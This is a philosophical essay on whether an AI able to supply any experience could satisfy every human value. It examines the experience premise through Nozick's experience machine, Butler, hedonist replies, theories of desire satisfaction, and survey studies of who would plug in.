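# Could a sufficiently capable AI satisfy any human value? Values, desires and manufactured experience

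## What is the argument that an AI could satisfy any value?

A person's values are the things that matter to her, such as her children's welfare, justice, or understanding how the world works. Most people expect few of their values to be fully satisfied, because time is limited, other people want incompatible things, and much of what is worth having is hard to get. An artificial intelligence (AI) that could produce any experience on demand seems to remove these obstacles. It could give everyone a life of friendship and success that felt completely real, without taking anything away from anyone else. Some writers on technology have concluded, with approval or alarm, that such a system could give people nearly everything they care about. Philosophers have discussed a similar idea since the 1970s, when Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give its user any experience, indistinguishable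 from reality.

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The AI can give anyone any experience.
2. For each value a person names, having the right experience satisfies it.
3. So the AI can satisfy any value.

Step 2 is the *experience premise*, the claim that having the right experience is enough to satisfy a value. The argument is valid if "satisfy" has the same meaning throughout, and the main difficulty is whether it does.

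We can grant step 1 for the sake of argument, and read "any experience" broadly. It includes sights and sounds, but also emotions, a sense of effort, and the memory of having worked at something for years, so that the person doesn't suspect that the AI was involved.

### Pills, virtual worlds and personal universes

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and rationality, describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy of actually discovering things. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much better that real discovery could not compete, and that Yudkowsky would have more fun taking them than doing the scientific work. Yudkowsky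 agreed that this was possible too, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Stock was surprised by this answer, and Yudkowsky had not expected him to be.

Stock and Yudkowsky agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether the extra fun was a reason to take the pill. Stock's remark, as Yudkowsky reports it, is a forecast about pleasure and about what people will choose. It shows that the pill satisfies what a scientist values only if one adds the experience premise, which Yudkowsky rejects. For him, the value of scientific discovery requires both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. A commenter on his essay doubted that a pill could supply even the joy, since the person would look for their accomplishment and find none. That is an objection to step 1, and a stronger AI avoids this problem by also supplying a false memory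 of the accomplishment.

Dan Faggella, who writes about the future of AI, goes further than Stock. In a 2022 essay for Emerj, an AI research and publishing company, he told his readers that they do not want a sports car, a loving family, meaningful goals, or almost anything else they claim to want. He argued that they want to satisfy certain needs and drives, and that the things they name are the means they happen to know of. Some of his examples come from a Reddit thread that asked people what they really wanted right now. The answers included a pizza, a hundred billion dollars, and a father who had died ten days before, and Faggella treats all three alike. He draws his evidence from the history of technology. Earlier generations would have asked for a donkey or a larger ice box, and many people who swore they had no use for a mobile phone now carry one. This history shows that people will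 drop one means for a better one, as they did with the ice box, which was only a way of keeping food cold. It does not show that the person who wanted their father back wanted him as a means to something else, and the claim has to hold in that case too if it is to cover every value.

In a later essay for Emerj (2023), Faggella predicts that AI-generated virtual worlds will cater almost entirely to the vast majority of human needs, and that most people will live most of their lives in them. A user might found a new field of science there while simulated admirers applaud. Faggella grants that the user may have built no real talent and achieved nothing outside the virtual world, but he asks "would you care?" if you felt more fulfilled there than anywhere in the real world.

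He intends this as a warning as well as a prediction. He compares people in such worlds to the Australian jewel beetle, which came close to being endangered because males were trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and texture excited them more than those of a female. He thinks a civilisation whose members spend their waking hours in isolated, pleasure-optimised worlds probably cannot sustain itself, and that they would be at the mercy of whoever controlled the hardware and software. He suggests policies such as taxes, bans or time limits on purely escapist technology, and public money for productive uses of the same tools. These worries about survival and power are different from the complaint that the founder of a simulated science has missed what she valued, and someone who fully accepts the experience premise can share them all.

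The same idea has been proposed as a solution in AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) starts from the problem of aligning an AI with everybody's values at once. He thinks that merging people's conflicting values would probably sacrifice someone's interests, so he proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe instead. Superintelligent AIs would run each universe and adjust it to its user's values, and the user would preferably forget that it was a simulation. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagines simulated paradises where a being that wants adventure gets adventure and a being that wants a proof that P≠NP gets the proof. P≠NP is the unproven conjecture that, for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but has no quick way to find one. If the conjecture is false,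 no proof of it exists, and the AI could produce only the feeling of having one. Yampolskiy sets out to satisfy people's values but ends by calling a personal universe a place where "virtually everyone can be happy". That step from values to happiness requires the experience premise, though he lists the effect of living in a "fake" world on well-being as a question for further study.

### Why the experience premise attracts people

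Part of the argument's appeal comes from how desire usually works. In the broad sense, a *desire* is any state that disposes a person to bring something about, whatever she feels or thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) says that the most widely held theory is of this kind. On that theory, to desire tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get one tea. Feelings normally accompany the disposition, so someone who wants tea finds the thought of it pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and she takes pleasure in its *seeming* to her that she has some. Since the pleasure follows the appearance, a good enough appearance should bring all of the pleasure and, one would think, end the desire.

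Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), defined desire on this pattern. A hungry animal keeps moving until something brings it to rest. Russell called this series of actions a behaviour-cycle and said that the animal desires whatever state of affairs ends the cycle in quiescence. He believed the definition also applied to human beings. He thought the basic element in desire was a push away from discomfort rather than a pull towards an ideal. Conscious desire adds a belief about what will bring the quiet, and Russell allowed that such beliefs can be wrong. This leaves room for Faggella's claim that people misdescribe their own wants. A scientist who believes that only a discovery will give her rest is mistaken if a pill would also do it.

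Too many things bring rest for rest to show what a person wanted. A sedative will stop a hungry man from looking for food, but it would be strange to conclude that he wanted a sedative. Russell's definition excludes interrupted cycles, so he could call the sedative an interruption. But then he needs a way to tell an interruption from a completion, and quiescence alone does not provide one.

*Goal-thinking vs desire-thinking*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, traces disputes of this kind to a difference in whether people treat a want as a goal to accomplish or as something to extinguish. If the aim is to extinguish the want, it doesn't matter whether the thing wanted ever happens, and ceasing to care is as good as getting it. If the aim is to accomplish a goal, falsely believing that one has done so is a disaster, because one stops trying. The author concedes that nobody thinks wholly in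 either way. There seems to be little reason to resist a change in one's favourite flavour of ice cream, but good reason to refuse a pill that would make one want to kill people. A commenter pointed out that some preferences are about the outside world and others are about one's own states, such as enjoying a meal. The experience premise is plainly true for preferences about one's own states, since an AI that gives a tense man the experience of relaxing has given him what he asked for, but the argument needs the premise to hold for preferences about the outside world as well.

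Neuroscience seems to offer a different sort of support. Faggella describes the drives for a career, for prestige or for a romantic partner as reward circuits, and if a desire is just a circuit that responds to a signal, the AI need only send the signal. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo came close to this view in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she identified pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system and, because this release helps to cause action, concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Timothy Schroeder disagreed after studying the evidence on the same system. Rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure independently of it, which suggests that its activity is one cause of pleasure and not the pleasure itself. On Schroeder's account, the system drives a kind of unconscious learning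 using representations of whatever the creature desires, which can be anything, including sunny weather. Finding the circuit therefore does not settle what the desire is for, since every human want presumably has some mechanism in the brain, including wants about things far outside it.

### Two meanings of "satisfy"

Much of the argument's force comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfy", which can refer to fulfilment or to felt satisfaction. *Fulfilment* occurs when what a desire or value is about is actually the case, whether or not the person knows. Philosophers usually mean this by satisfying a desire, and they compare desires to commands, which call for the world to change to match them. *Felt satisfaction* is an experience of contentment or of a craving ending, and it can occur without fulfilment.

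Fulfilment and felt satisfaction can each occur without the other. Suppose a man wants his daughter to survive an operation. If she survives but the surgeon has not phoned yet, his desire is fulfilled while he is still worried. If the hospital confuses her with another patient and phones with good news while she is dying, he feels satisfied even though his desire is not fulfilled.

If "satisfy" means felt satisfaction, the experience premise holds, because contentment is one of the experiences the AI can supply. But then the conclusion is only that the AI could make anyone feel content, which step 1 already granted. If "satisfy" means fulfilment, the conclusion is worth arguing about, but the experience premise now implies that having the experience of making a discovery makes it true that one has made a discovery, which, taken at face value, is false. Anyone who accepts the premise in the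 sense of felt satisfaction and then draws the conclusion in the sense of fulfilment has changed the meaning of "satisfy" partway through the argument.

A defender can still keep both fulfilment and the premise by claiming that people value only experiences. If the scientist valued only the joy all along, then the pill fulfils that value. Faggella's 2022 essay comes close to saying this. But making an AI more powerful does not make this claim about human values any more likely to be true.

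### Three routes to the same conclusion

Take a chemist who values making a scientific discovery. Three routes are open to an AI that sets out to satisfy her.

An AI can make a scientist feel satisfied without her having discovered anything. She could take Stock's pill, or spend ten years in a simulated laboratory where a false result looks true and simulated colleagues award her a prize.

An AI could help someone who values making a discovery in chemistry to make a real one. It might teach her, build her instruments and steer her towards a problem she can solve. When she solves it, chemists learn something nobody knew before. But the AI has to be careful how much it helps. If it finds the result and hands it over, she hasn't made the discovery herself, which is what she valued. Yudkowsky similarly cares whether people reached a good state by their own efforts, and a hidden puppet master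 could change his judgement of an outcome even if nobody inside it ever found out.

The AI can also change what the chemist values. A drug, an operation or long persuasion can stop her caring about discovery, or make her care instead about something she already has, such as a well-kept garden. Faggella discusses a voluntary form of this, in which people remove or redirect their drives and get from a video game, say, the rich fulfilment they used to get from time with the people they love. The chemist's old value is no closer to being fulfilled, because she has only stopped holding it.

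The numbered argument relies only on supplying the experience, so refuting the experience premise does not refute the conclusion. Someone could still argue that an AI can satisfy any value by supplying the valued thing itself or, where that fails, by altering the people who hold the value. Each of those claims needs its own defence.

### Two replies

People who resist the argument tend to say either that values are about the world or that values are not desires.

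The claim that values are about the world directly contradicts the experience premise. The chemist values a discovery, which requires more than a state of her mind, so no experience alone can fulfil that value. The same is true of ordinary desires, as even a flawless hallucination of tea does not fulfil a desire for tea.

The more usual reply is that values are not desires. On this view, even if an AI satisfied every desire a person has, in the broad sense of any state that disposes her to bring something about, she might still lack what she values, because valuing is a different attitude from wanting (accounts of valuing differ a good deal). This reply answers the argument less directly, since it leaves open what values are about. If people only ever valued and wanted experiences of their own, the AI could satisfy their values as easily as their desires, even if valuing and wanting were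 different attitudes.

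## Is a value satisfied by an experience?

The best-known argument against the idea that people only ever want experiences of their own comes from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Joseph Butler. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he distinguished self-love, everyone's general desire for their own happiness, from their many particular desires, such as those for food, honour, revenge or the good of a friend. He thought self-love aims at something internal, such as enjoyment, while particular desires aim at things outside the person. He argued that our pleasure in getting something depends on our wanting it. Bread pleases a hungry man and swallowing a stone does not, and he thought the only explanation was that the man has an appetite for bread and none for stones. If the pleasure depends on the desire, the desire has to be for something other than that pleasure.

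### A parent who wants a child to be safe

Suppose a woman's son is sailing alone across an ocean, and she wants him to be safe. She is overjoyed when she gets a message that he has reached port. The same message about somebody else's son would hardly affect her, because she has no strong desire for his safety. An AI could make her just as happy by forging the message, but only because she wants her son to be safe, and the forgery does not make him safe.

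Butler discussed nearly this case when he asked what gratifies benevolence. He said that benevolence as a virtue is gratified by knowing that one has tried to do good, but as a natural affection it is gratified only by "the actual accomplishment" of the good. So if the woman taught her son to sail and checked his boat carefully, she has something to be glad of even if he drowns, but she doesn't have what she wanted for him.

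People sometimes object that the desire and the joy of fulfilling it are both hers, so she must have been pursuing her own happiness all along. Butler replied that in this sense every action comes from self-love, even that of a man who knowingly ruins himself to save a friend or destroy an enemy. We would then need new words to distinguish this man from someone who coolly calculates his own advantage. Nearly three centuries later, a reader of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky's essay about the discovery pill, made the same objection, suggesting that happiness is the final reason for any action by convention, much as people write QED at the end of a proof. Adopting that convention would leave open whether the woman would settle for a forged message.

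The philosopher Elliott Sober found a more serious gap in Butler's argument. According to *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a course handout on Sober's work with David Sloan Wilson, a hedonist can agree that pleasure comes from fulfilling desires for external things, and add that people have those desires because they want pleasure. On this view, the hungry man wants bread for the pleasure of eating it. Butler showed that the desire for bread comes before the pleasure, but he did not rule out that a desire for pleasure causes the desire for bread.

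Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two possible answers to Sober but thinks Butler's argument still blocks the common inference from the fact that getting what we want pleases us to the conclusion that we want only pleasure for its own sake. Someone who wanted something for itself would also be pleased to get it, so the pleasure is no evidence either way.

A choice between a thing and the pleasure of believing you have it would be evidence of which one you value. Suppose an AI offers the sailor's mother two futures and tells her that she will forget having chosen. In one, her son reaches port, but she believes for the rest of her life that he drowned. In the other, he drowns, and she receives cheerful forged letters from him until she dies. If she wanted his safety only for her own peace of mind, she should choose the letters, since they would give her that peace. If she chooses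 the future in which he lives, she wants his safety for its own sake. A hedonist might answer that she chooses it only because the thought of letting him drown is so painful. But she would soon forget that pain, and someone who cared only about her own feelings would accept it to avoid decades of mourning.

Butler overstated his case when he said that *all* particular appetites are for external things. Some are for a state of the person who has them, like a tense man's wish to relax, and an experience can fulfil those.

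### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) posed a similar choice about a whole life. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside the tank, you believe the experiences are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick assumed we would refuse and gave three reasons.

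Nozick wrote that we want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. In some cases, he added, we want the experience only because we first want to do the thing, which is the order of explanation Butler gave. Nozick then asked why we should want to do things rather than merely experience doing them, and left the question open.

We also want to *be* a certain sort of person. Nozick called someone in the tank an "indeterminate blob" and claimed there is no answer to whether such a person is brave, kind or witty. This seems too strong for some versions of the machine. If the machine scripts the user's decisions, a woman who experiences running into a burning house to save someone has not been brave, because she decided nothing. But a machine could supply only the fire and let her decide how to respond. Soldiers who charge a position that turns out to be empty are still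 brave, and perhaps she is too. So how much this reason counts against an AI depends on how much the AI leaves to its user.

Nozick's remaining reason was that the machine confines us to a man-made reality, while many people want contact with something deeper. He thought this helps explain why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality. This reason will not persuade someone who doubts that a deeper reality exists.

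In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the experience machine with a weaker requirement, that we be connected to what is actually the case, whether or not it is deep. He also gave an example that involves no machine. A man is proud of his art, but the critics who praise it laugh at him in private. His seemingly faithful wife has affairs, and his seemingly loving children detest him. He never finds out, and he enjoys his life enormously. Few of us would want this life for our own children, however pleasant it feels. Nozick explains that the man doesn't just want to take pleasure in these things, since "he wants them to be so". He takes pleasure in his children's love because he thinks they love him, but the thought alone is not what pleases him.

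A natural suggestion is that the man lacks only a *feeling* of being in touch with reality. But he has that feeling already, and as Nozick pointed out, the machine can supply it to anyone. Nozick also considered a machine that gives everyone the same coordinated illusion. He found it less objectionable than solitary illusions but objectionable all the same, because we want both the sharing and the actuality. (He set aside the metaphysical question of whether the world inside the machine might itself count as real.)

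Nozick saw nothing wrong with using the experience machine for a while, and his objection was not a general distrust of pleasure. He also did not think the machine merely lacked some further service. He imagined a transformation machine that turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and a result machine that brings about in the world any result she would have produced. He complained that such devices would be living our lives for us.

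His argument is usually taken as an attack on hedonism. For that purpose, it matters a good deal how many people would refuse to plug in, and surveys have since tried to measure this. The experience premise is easier to refute because it is a claim about every value that anyone has. If even one person wants to be loved by her children and would not settle for seeming to be, she has a value that the right experience doesn't fulfil.

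### The event and the experience of it

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky considers both the experience without the fact, as with Nozick's artist, and the fact without the experience. He says he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and he can't think of any lifeless object that he values as an end. He also would not enter a *holodeck*, the simulated environment of *Star Trek*, to live among convincing imitations of people, even if he could take a pill to forget that they were imitations. As with the discovery pill, his moral intuition requires "both the objective and subjective component to grant full value".

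Yudkowsky holds that an experience is necessary for full value but not sufficient, so his view contradicts the experience premise even though it gives experience a large role. He also explains why it is so easy to slip from "necessary" to "sufficient". If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, less pain is one consequence, but it needn't be the only one or the one he cares about most. In the same way, happiness could follow from nearly everything we do, and could even be the most important result, without being the only thing we do it for. To reduce all values to happiness, one would have to show that nothing else ever counts.

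Yudkowsky says that everything he values involves people and their experiences *somewhere*, but he doesn't specify whose experiences. In his example of scientific discovery, the experience that matters is the discoverer's joy. When a mother wants her son to be safe, the important experiences are the son's, and his safety would be just as valuable if she never heard of it. But the AI in the original argument offers her only experiences of her own.

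Some people reject the subjective half of the requirement. A botanist may want a rare moss to survive on an uninhabited island although nobody will ever see it. She disagrees with Yudkowsky about the screensaver, but she is further from the experience premise than he is, because her value involves no experience.

### Silverstein: why we want reality

Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) is the most determined hedonist reply to Nozick. His hedonism is a theory of *welfare*, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It holds that happiness, understood as a psychological state, is the only thing good in itself for anyone.

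Silverstein agrees with Nozick that we care about more than our experiences, but denies that this tells us anything about welfare. He thinks it seems to because the word "matters" is ambiguous. If I say it matters to me whether it rains today, I mean only that I have hopes which depend on the weather. If I say philosophy is all that matters in life, I am probably making a claim about what a good life consists of. Silverstein thinks Nozick's argument works only if the word changes from the first meaning to the second. As he reads it, Nozick starts from the fact that we care about more than how our lives feel, infers that more than this matters, and concludes that a good life contains more than happiness.

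A critic of hedonism could fill the gap with a principle that connects what we want to what is good for us, and Silverstein considers several. Welfare can't simply be getting what we want, because people often get what they wanted most and are no better off. A thing isn't shown to be good for us by the fact that nearly everyone wants it, since nearly everyone wants wealth and some people live well without it. The critic might then appeal only to things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. In response, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have laced their cigarettes with a chemical so addictive that the whole world craves smoking for its own sake. Nobody enjoys it, everyone neglects the rest of life for it, and everyone refuses a cure when offered one. It would be odd to say that smoking is the one thing that is good for these people. So even a widespread desire for something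 for its own sake is only fallible evidence that the thing is good for us.

But even fallible evidence counts, and nearly everyone Silverstein has in mind recoils from the machine, so he tries to explain the reaction away. He adopts the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton's theory that we acquire desires by conditioning. For example, a student takes up philosophy because it makes her happy. The happiness reinforces the desire, and in time she wants to study philosophy for its own sake and would continue even if it stopped making her happy. Silverstein adds what Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it, while people absorbed in other things find it. Conditioning therefore strengthens our desires for things like friendship or knowledge and weakens any desire to pursue happiness directly.

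The same process would give us a strong attachment to reality. We repeatedly find that being deceived ends in suffering, so we come to hate deception even where it would do us no harm. The machine is a rare case where losing touch with reality doesn't hurt and aiming straight at happiness would work, but we judge it with feelings we formed in a world where neither was true. Silverstein thinks it is good that we have these feelings, although he also thinks our lives would go better for us on the machine.

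Silverstein's account answers the question that Nozick left in brackets by explaining why people might want to do things and not merely experience doing them. It also allows the hedonist to treat the refusal to plug in as sincere. The account rests on a psychological theory that Silverstein calls controversial in parts, though he says his argument only requires happiness to play a large part in forming our desires.

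He also claims that the theory positively supports hedonism. He argues that all our desires point back to happiness, which would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good in itself for us. I don't think any coincidence is left to explain. If happiness is what reinforces desires, we should expect our desires to be connected with happiness whatever is good for us, just as we should expect a dog trained with biscuits to do things that have led to biscuits.

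Silverstein's explanation doesn't support the experience premise, though, because it explains how people come to want contact with reality *for its own sake*, and so can't also show that they don't want it. In a note he quotes Brandt, who says that past happiness may have produced our present desires, but that what we now want may be knowledge or the welfare of our children. Natural selection presumably explains much of why parents love their children, but no one concludes that parents really want more copies of their genes. The sailor's mother may similarly love her son because of the joy he once gave her, but what she wants now is his safety. Explaining how she came to want it doesn't show that she wants it as a means to pleasure now, as Sober's hedonist needed her to.

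### Heathwood: believing that one has what one wants

Chris Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, reaches a similar view of welfare from the opposite direction. He begins with the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and revises it to deal with objections until he arrives at the theory that welfare consists in *believing* one is getting what one wants. A person gains welfare at a given time if she wants something for its own sake at that time and believes that she has it. The amount she gains equals the strength of the desire. She loses welfare in the same way when she believes that she doesn't have what she wants, and the welfare in her life is the total:

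welfare = (strength of desires she believes fulfilled) − (strength of desires she believes unfulfilled)

Suppose at some moment the sailor's mother has just two desires of this sort. She wants her son to be safe, with strength 10, and she wants a quiet evening, with strength 2, but the neighbours are having a party. If she believes her son is safe, her score is 10 − 2 = 8, whether the message came from him or a forger. If she believes he has drowned, her score is −10 − 2 = −12, even if he is safe.

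Heathwood argues that this is also the best form of hedonism, because being pleased that something is so just is wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. One apparent counterexample is a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, wanted again as an adult, and hated when he got some. He seemed to have a desire that he knew was fulfilled but that brought him no pleasure. He replies that the desire disappeared with the first mouthful, so he never wanted the taste and believed he had it at the same time. In the opposite case, his wife unexpectedly massages his shoulders and he enjoys something he had not been wanting. He replies that he began to want it as soon as he felt it.

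If Heathwood is right, Butler's link between pleasure and desire is part of what pleasure is, though the desire needn't come before the pleasure. The mother can be pleased that her son is safe only if she wants him to be safe. Heathwood's theory also implies that the life of Nozick's deceived artist contains a great deal of welfare. Heathwood suggests that we think poorly of this life because we also judge lives by their dignity, virtue and achievement, and it does badly on those measures. Though he doesn't think it necessary, he offers unconvinced readers an amendment on which a pleasure counts for more when the thing that pleases us is true, so a deluded life contains less welfare than a real life that feels identical.

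None of this fulfils the artist's desires. Heathwood uses "satisfaction" of a desire to mean its fulfilment, not a feeling. He calls his own theory unusual because it allows something to be good for a person even if it satisfies none of her desires. The forged message gives the mother 10 units of welfare, but her desire is still unfulfilled.

If either Silverstein or Heathwood is right about welfare, an AI that could produce any experience could make anyone's life go extremely well for them. But neither supports the AI argument's conclusion that it could fulfil everything a person values.

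### When fulfilment does not benefit anyone

On Heathwood's theory, the mother benefits even though her desire is not fulfilled. A desire can also be fulfilled without benefiting the person who has it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. You feel sympathy and strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your ever hearing of it. Your desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone better as a result.

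Parfit considers the *Success Theory*, which counts only a person's desires about his own life. He applies it to an exile who cannot communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never learns of it, the theory implies that his life is no worse, since his wish for his children to live was not really about his own life. But suppose he tried hard to bring them up well and their lives go badly because of his mistakes. The theory implies that this is bad for him, even if he never knows, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not.

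We might well disagree with these verdicts, and many parents would find the one about the avalanche strange. But nobody disputes that the father wanted his child to live and that the child is dead, so the disagreement would be about whether he is worse off.

The *scope problem* is the difficulty of saying which fulfilled desires benefit the person who has them. Heathwood proposes that you must be aware that a desire is fulfilled to benefit from it, so the stranger's recovery does nothing for you because you don't know about it. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, doesn't think awareness resolves the problem. Suppose you have kept hoping for the stranger's recovery for years and then learn that it has happened. It still doesn't seem to Barrett that you are better off simply because your desire is fulfilled.

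Barrett's own answer is that desires differ in *whose sake* they are for. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and she might reasonably complain if it is for his own. The agent, the thing wanted and the strength of the desire can be the same in both cases, so Barrett adds a fourth element and gives desires the form D(A, x, s, t), in which agent A wants x with strength s for the sake of t. Something is good for A to the extent that A wants it for A's own sake, so that t is A. You want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit you. Someone who does her duty even though it leaves her much worse off may be doing what she most wants, but it can still be a real sacrifice if she wants it for other people's sake.

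Close relationships are more complicated, but Barrett's account works well for them. A parent can tell a child to wear a helmet "for me" and mean it. The sailor's mother presumably wants her son to be safe for his sake and her own. If he drowns, they both lose something, which fits the common belief that parents are worse off when their children come to harm.

Barrett explains what is good for someone by what she wants for her own sake. This may look circular, if wanting something for someone's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them. Barrett replies with the example of a parent who tells a grown-up child living a life of debauchery and villainy that he wants the child to be a good person, for the child's sake, even if this makes the child worse off. That desire seems intelligible, so wanting something for someone's sake is different from wanting it because it is good for them.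 A harder case for Barrett is a woman who, for no reason, wants a complete stranger to recover, for her own sake rather than the stranger's. His account implies that the recovery benefits the woman. Barrett says that his intuitions about this case are indecisive, and he classes it with pointless desires, such as wanting to count blades of grass, which every theory of this kind has to deal with.

Barrett leaves open whether a person must also know that her desire has been fulfilled to benefit from it. Paul Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that she benefits only if she is aware both that she has what she wants and that she wants it. This resembles Yudkowsky's requirement of a real event and an experience of it, applied to what is good for the person. By this standard, you don't benefit from the stranger's recovery if you never learn of it, and the sailor's mother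 doesn't benefit from a forged message, since her son is not safe.

### A hedonist can reject the experience premise

Hedonists about welfare can consistently reject the experience premise, even though their view seems to support the claim that an AI could satisfy every value. Suppose Silverstein's work convinces the sailor's mother that nothing is good for her except her own happiness, and she believes her life would go best if she took the forged letters. She can still refuse them, because she also cares about her son, and her theory of welfare doesn't imply that the letters would keep him alive.

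She can't combine this refusal with *psychological* hedonism, the claim that people want nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure. That claim would rescue the experience premise, but Butler attacked it, and Silverstein's explanation of our attachment to reality doesn't assume it. People easily confuse it with hedonism about welfare because only pleasure counts in both views, but hedonism about welfare is about what is good for people rather than what they want.

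Someone can reject the experience premise even if she believes that pleasure is the only good thing. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it. If an AI gave her the perfect experience of living in a world without suffering while billions of other people went on suffering, her value would be almost entirely unfulfilled. To fulfil it, the AI would have to make those people happy. It might do that by putting each of them into an experience machine, and she might approve, but it would then be fulfilling her value by changing the world, and her own experience would contribute very little.

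## Would people choose the experience machine?

Nozick assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug in, and most philosophers agreed until about 2010, when some of them began to run surveys. They mostly wanted to test hedonism about welfare, so they often asked what would be best for someone rather than what that person values. Several of the results are therefore less direct evidence about the experience premise than they seem.

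Dan Weijers ran the clearest test of Nozick's own wording, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). In August 2012 he gave forms to four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each form described one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred to stay in reality.

Weijers also asked people for their reasons. *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that about a third of those who refused gave a reason that broke the terms of the thought experiment, such as doubting that the machine would work as promised. Another tenth found the machine scary or unnatural, and 9 per cent thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. Some wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick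 had said that everyone else could plug in too.

A student who refuses to enter the experience machine may be attached to her current life, distrust the device, feel obligated to people who need her, or prefer reality for its own sake. Later experimenters changed the scenario to remove one or another of these reasons and counted how many people still refused.

### Attachment to one's present life

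*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that this bias explains most refusals of the machine, and cited evidence of it from ordinary choices. When experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, only about 10 per cent chose to swap. In another study, some electricity customers had a reliable, expensive supply and others had a cheaper, less reliable one. Both groups mostly wanted to keep what they had, and only 6 per cent of each wanted the other group's supply.

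The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose detecting status quo bias with a reversal test, which reverses the choice. Researchers can tell people who refuse to enter the machine that they are already in it, then offer them reality. If they refuse that too, they may simply prefer to stay where they are.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) did this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* In his story, a man comes to your door on a Saturday morning, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had "no previous exposure to philosophy". There were 24 in each of three groups:

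- He told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent chose to leave the machine.
- He told another group that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 13 per cent chose to leave.
- He told the remaining group that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50 per cent chose to leave.

The 13 per cent represents three students who would rather be in prison than in a simulation, so setting it beside Weijers's 84 per cent, as is sometimes done, exaggerates how much reversing the question weakens the preference for reality. The 54 per cent is a fairer comparison, but De Brigard never tested Nozick's wording, so the two figures still come from different students in different countries. His groups were also small. With 24 people, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure of about 35 to 72 per cent.

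Attachment to the familiar, or status quo bias, probably explains some refusals, but it can't explain why anyone left De Brigard's machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people in this scenario are already in the machine, so the bias favours staying. The 13 students in the first group who chose to leave did so for a life they knew nothing about, though some may have been curious.

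If life as a rich artist would be more pleasant, both hedonists and those who think people value reality should expect people to leave, yet half chose to stay in the Monaco case. Basil Smith (2011) noticed that leaving would also mean losing everyone they knew. He tried similar stories on a more varied sample in two countries. In one story, he stressed that leaving meant starting life afresh, and 71 per cent seem to have chosen to stay, compared with 59 per cent in a version of De Brigard's story that described the outside life as completely different. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have exaggerated the apparent status quo bias, but thinks some bias remains.

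De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks psychological factors may explain the reluctance to plug in, and he now mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias. A cautious person could turn down an unfamiliar life without caring whether it was real.

Attachment to one's present life may not always be a bias. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues use "status quo bias" for a general preference for sticking with an option one has already chosen, without calling that preference irrational. Keeping a mug because it is already yours may be irrational, but a man who would not exchange his wife for a wittier one is not making the same mistake. Someone who refuses the machine because of particular people and projects reveals something about her values. It is harder to interpret the choice of the students who stayed in De Brigard's machine this way,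 since they had just learned that their lives were a program. At least some of them may have been content with the experience.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to avoid favouring either option. In his story, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers told students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, to assume that the machine always works perfectly, and to say what would be best for Boris. Of the 77 who answered, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

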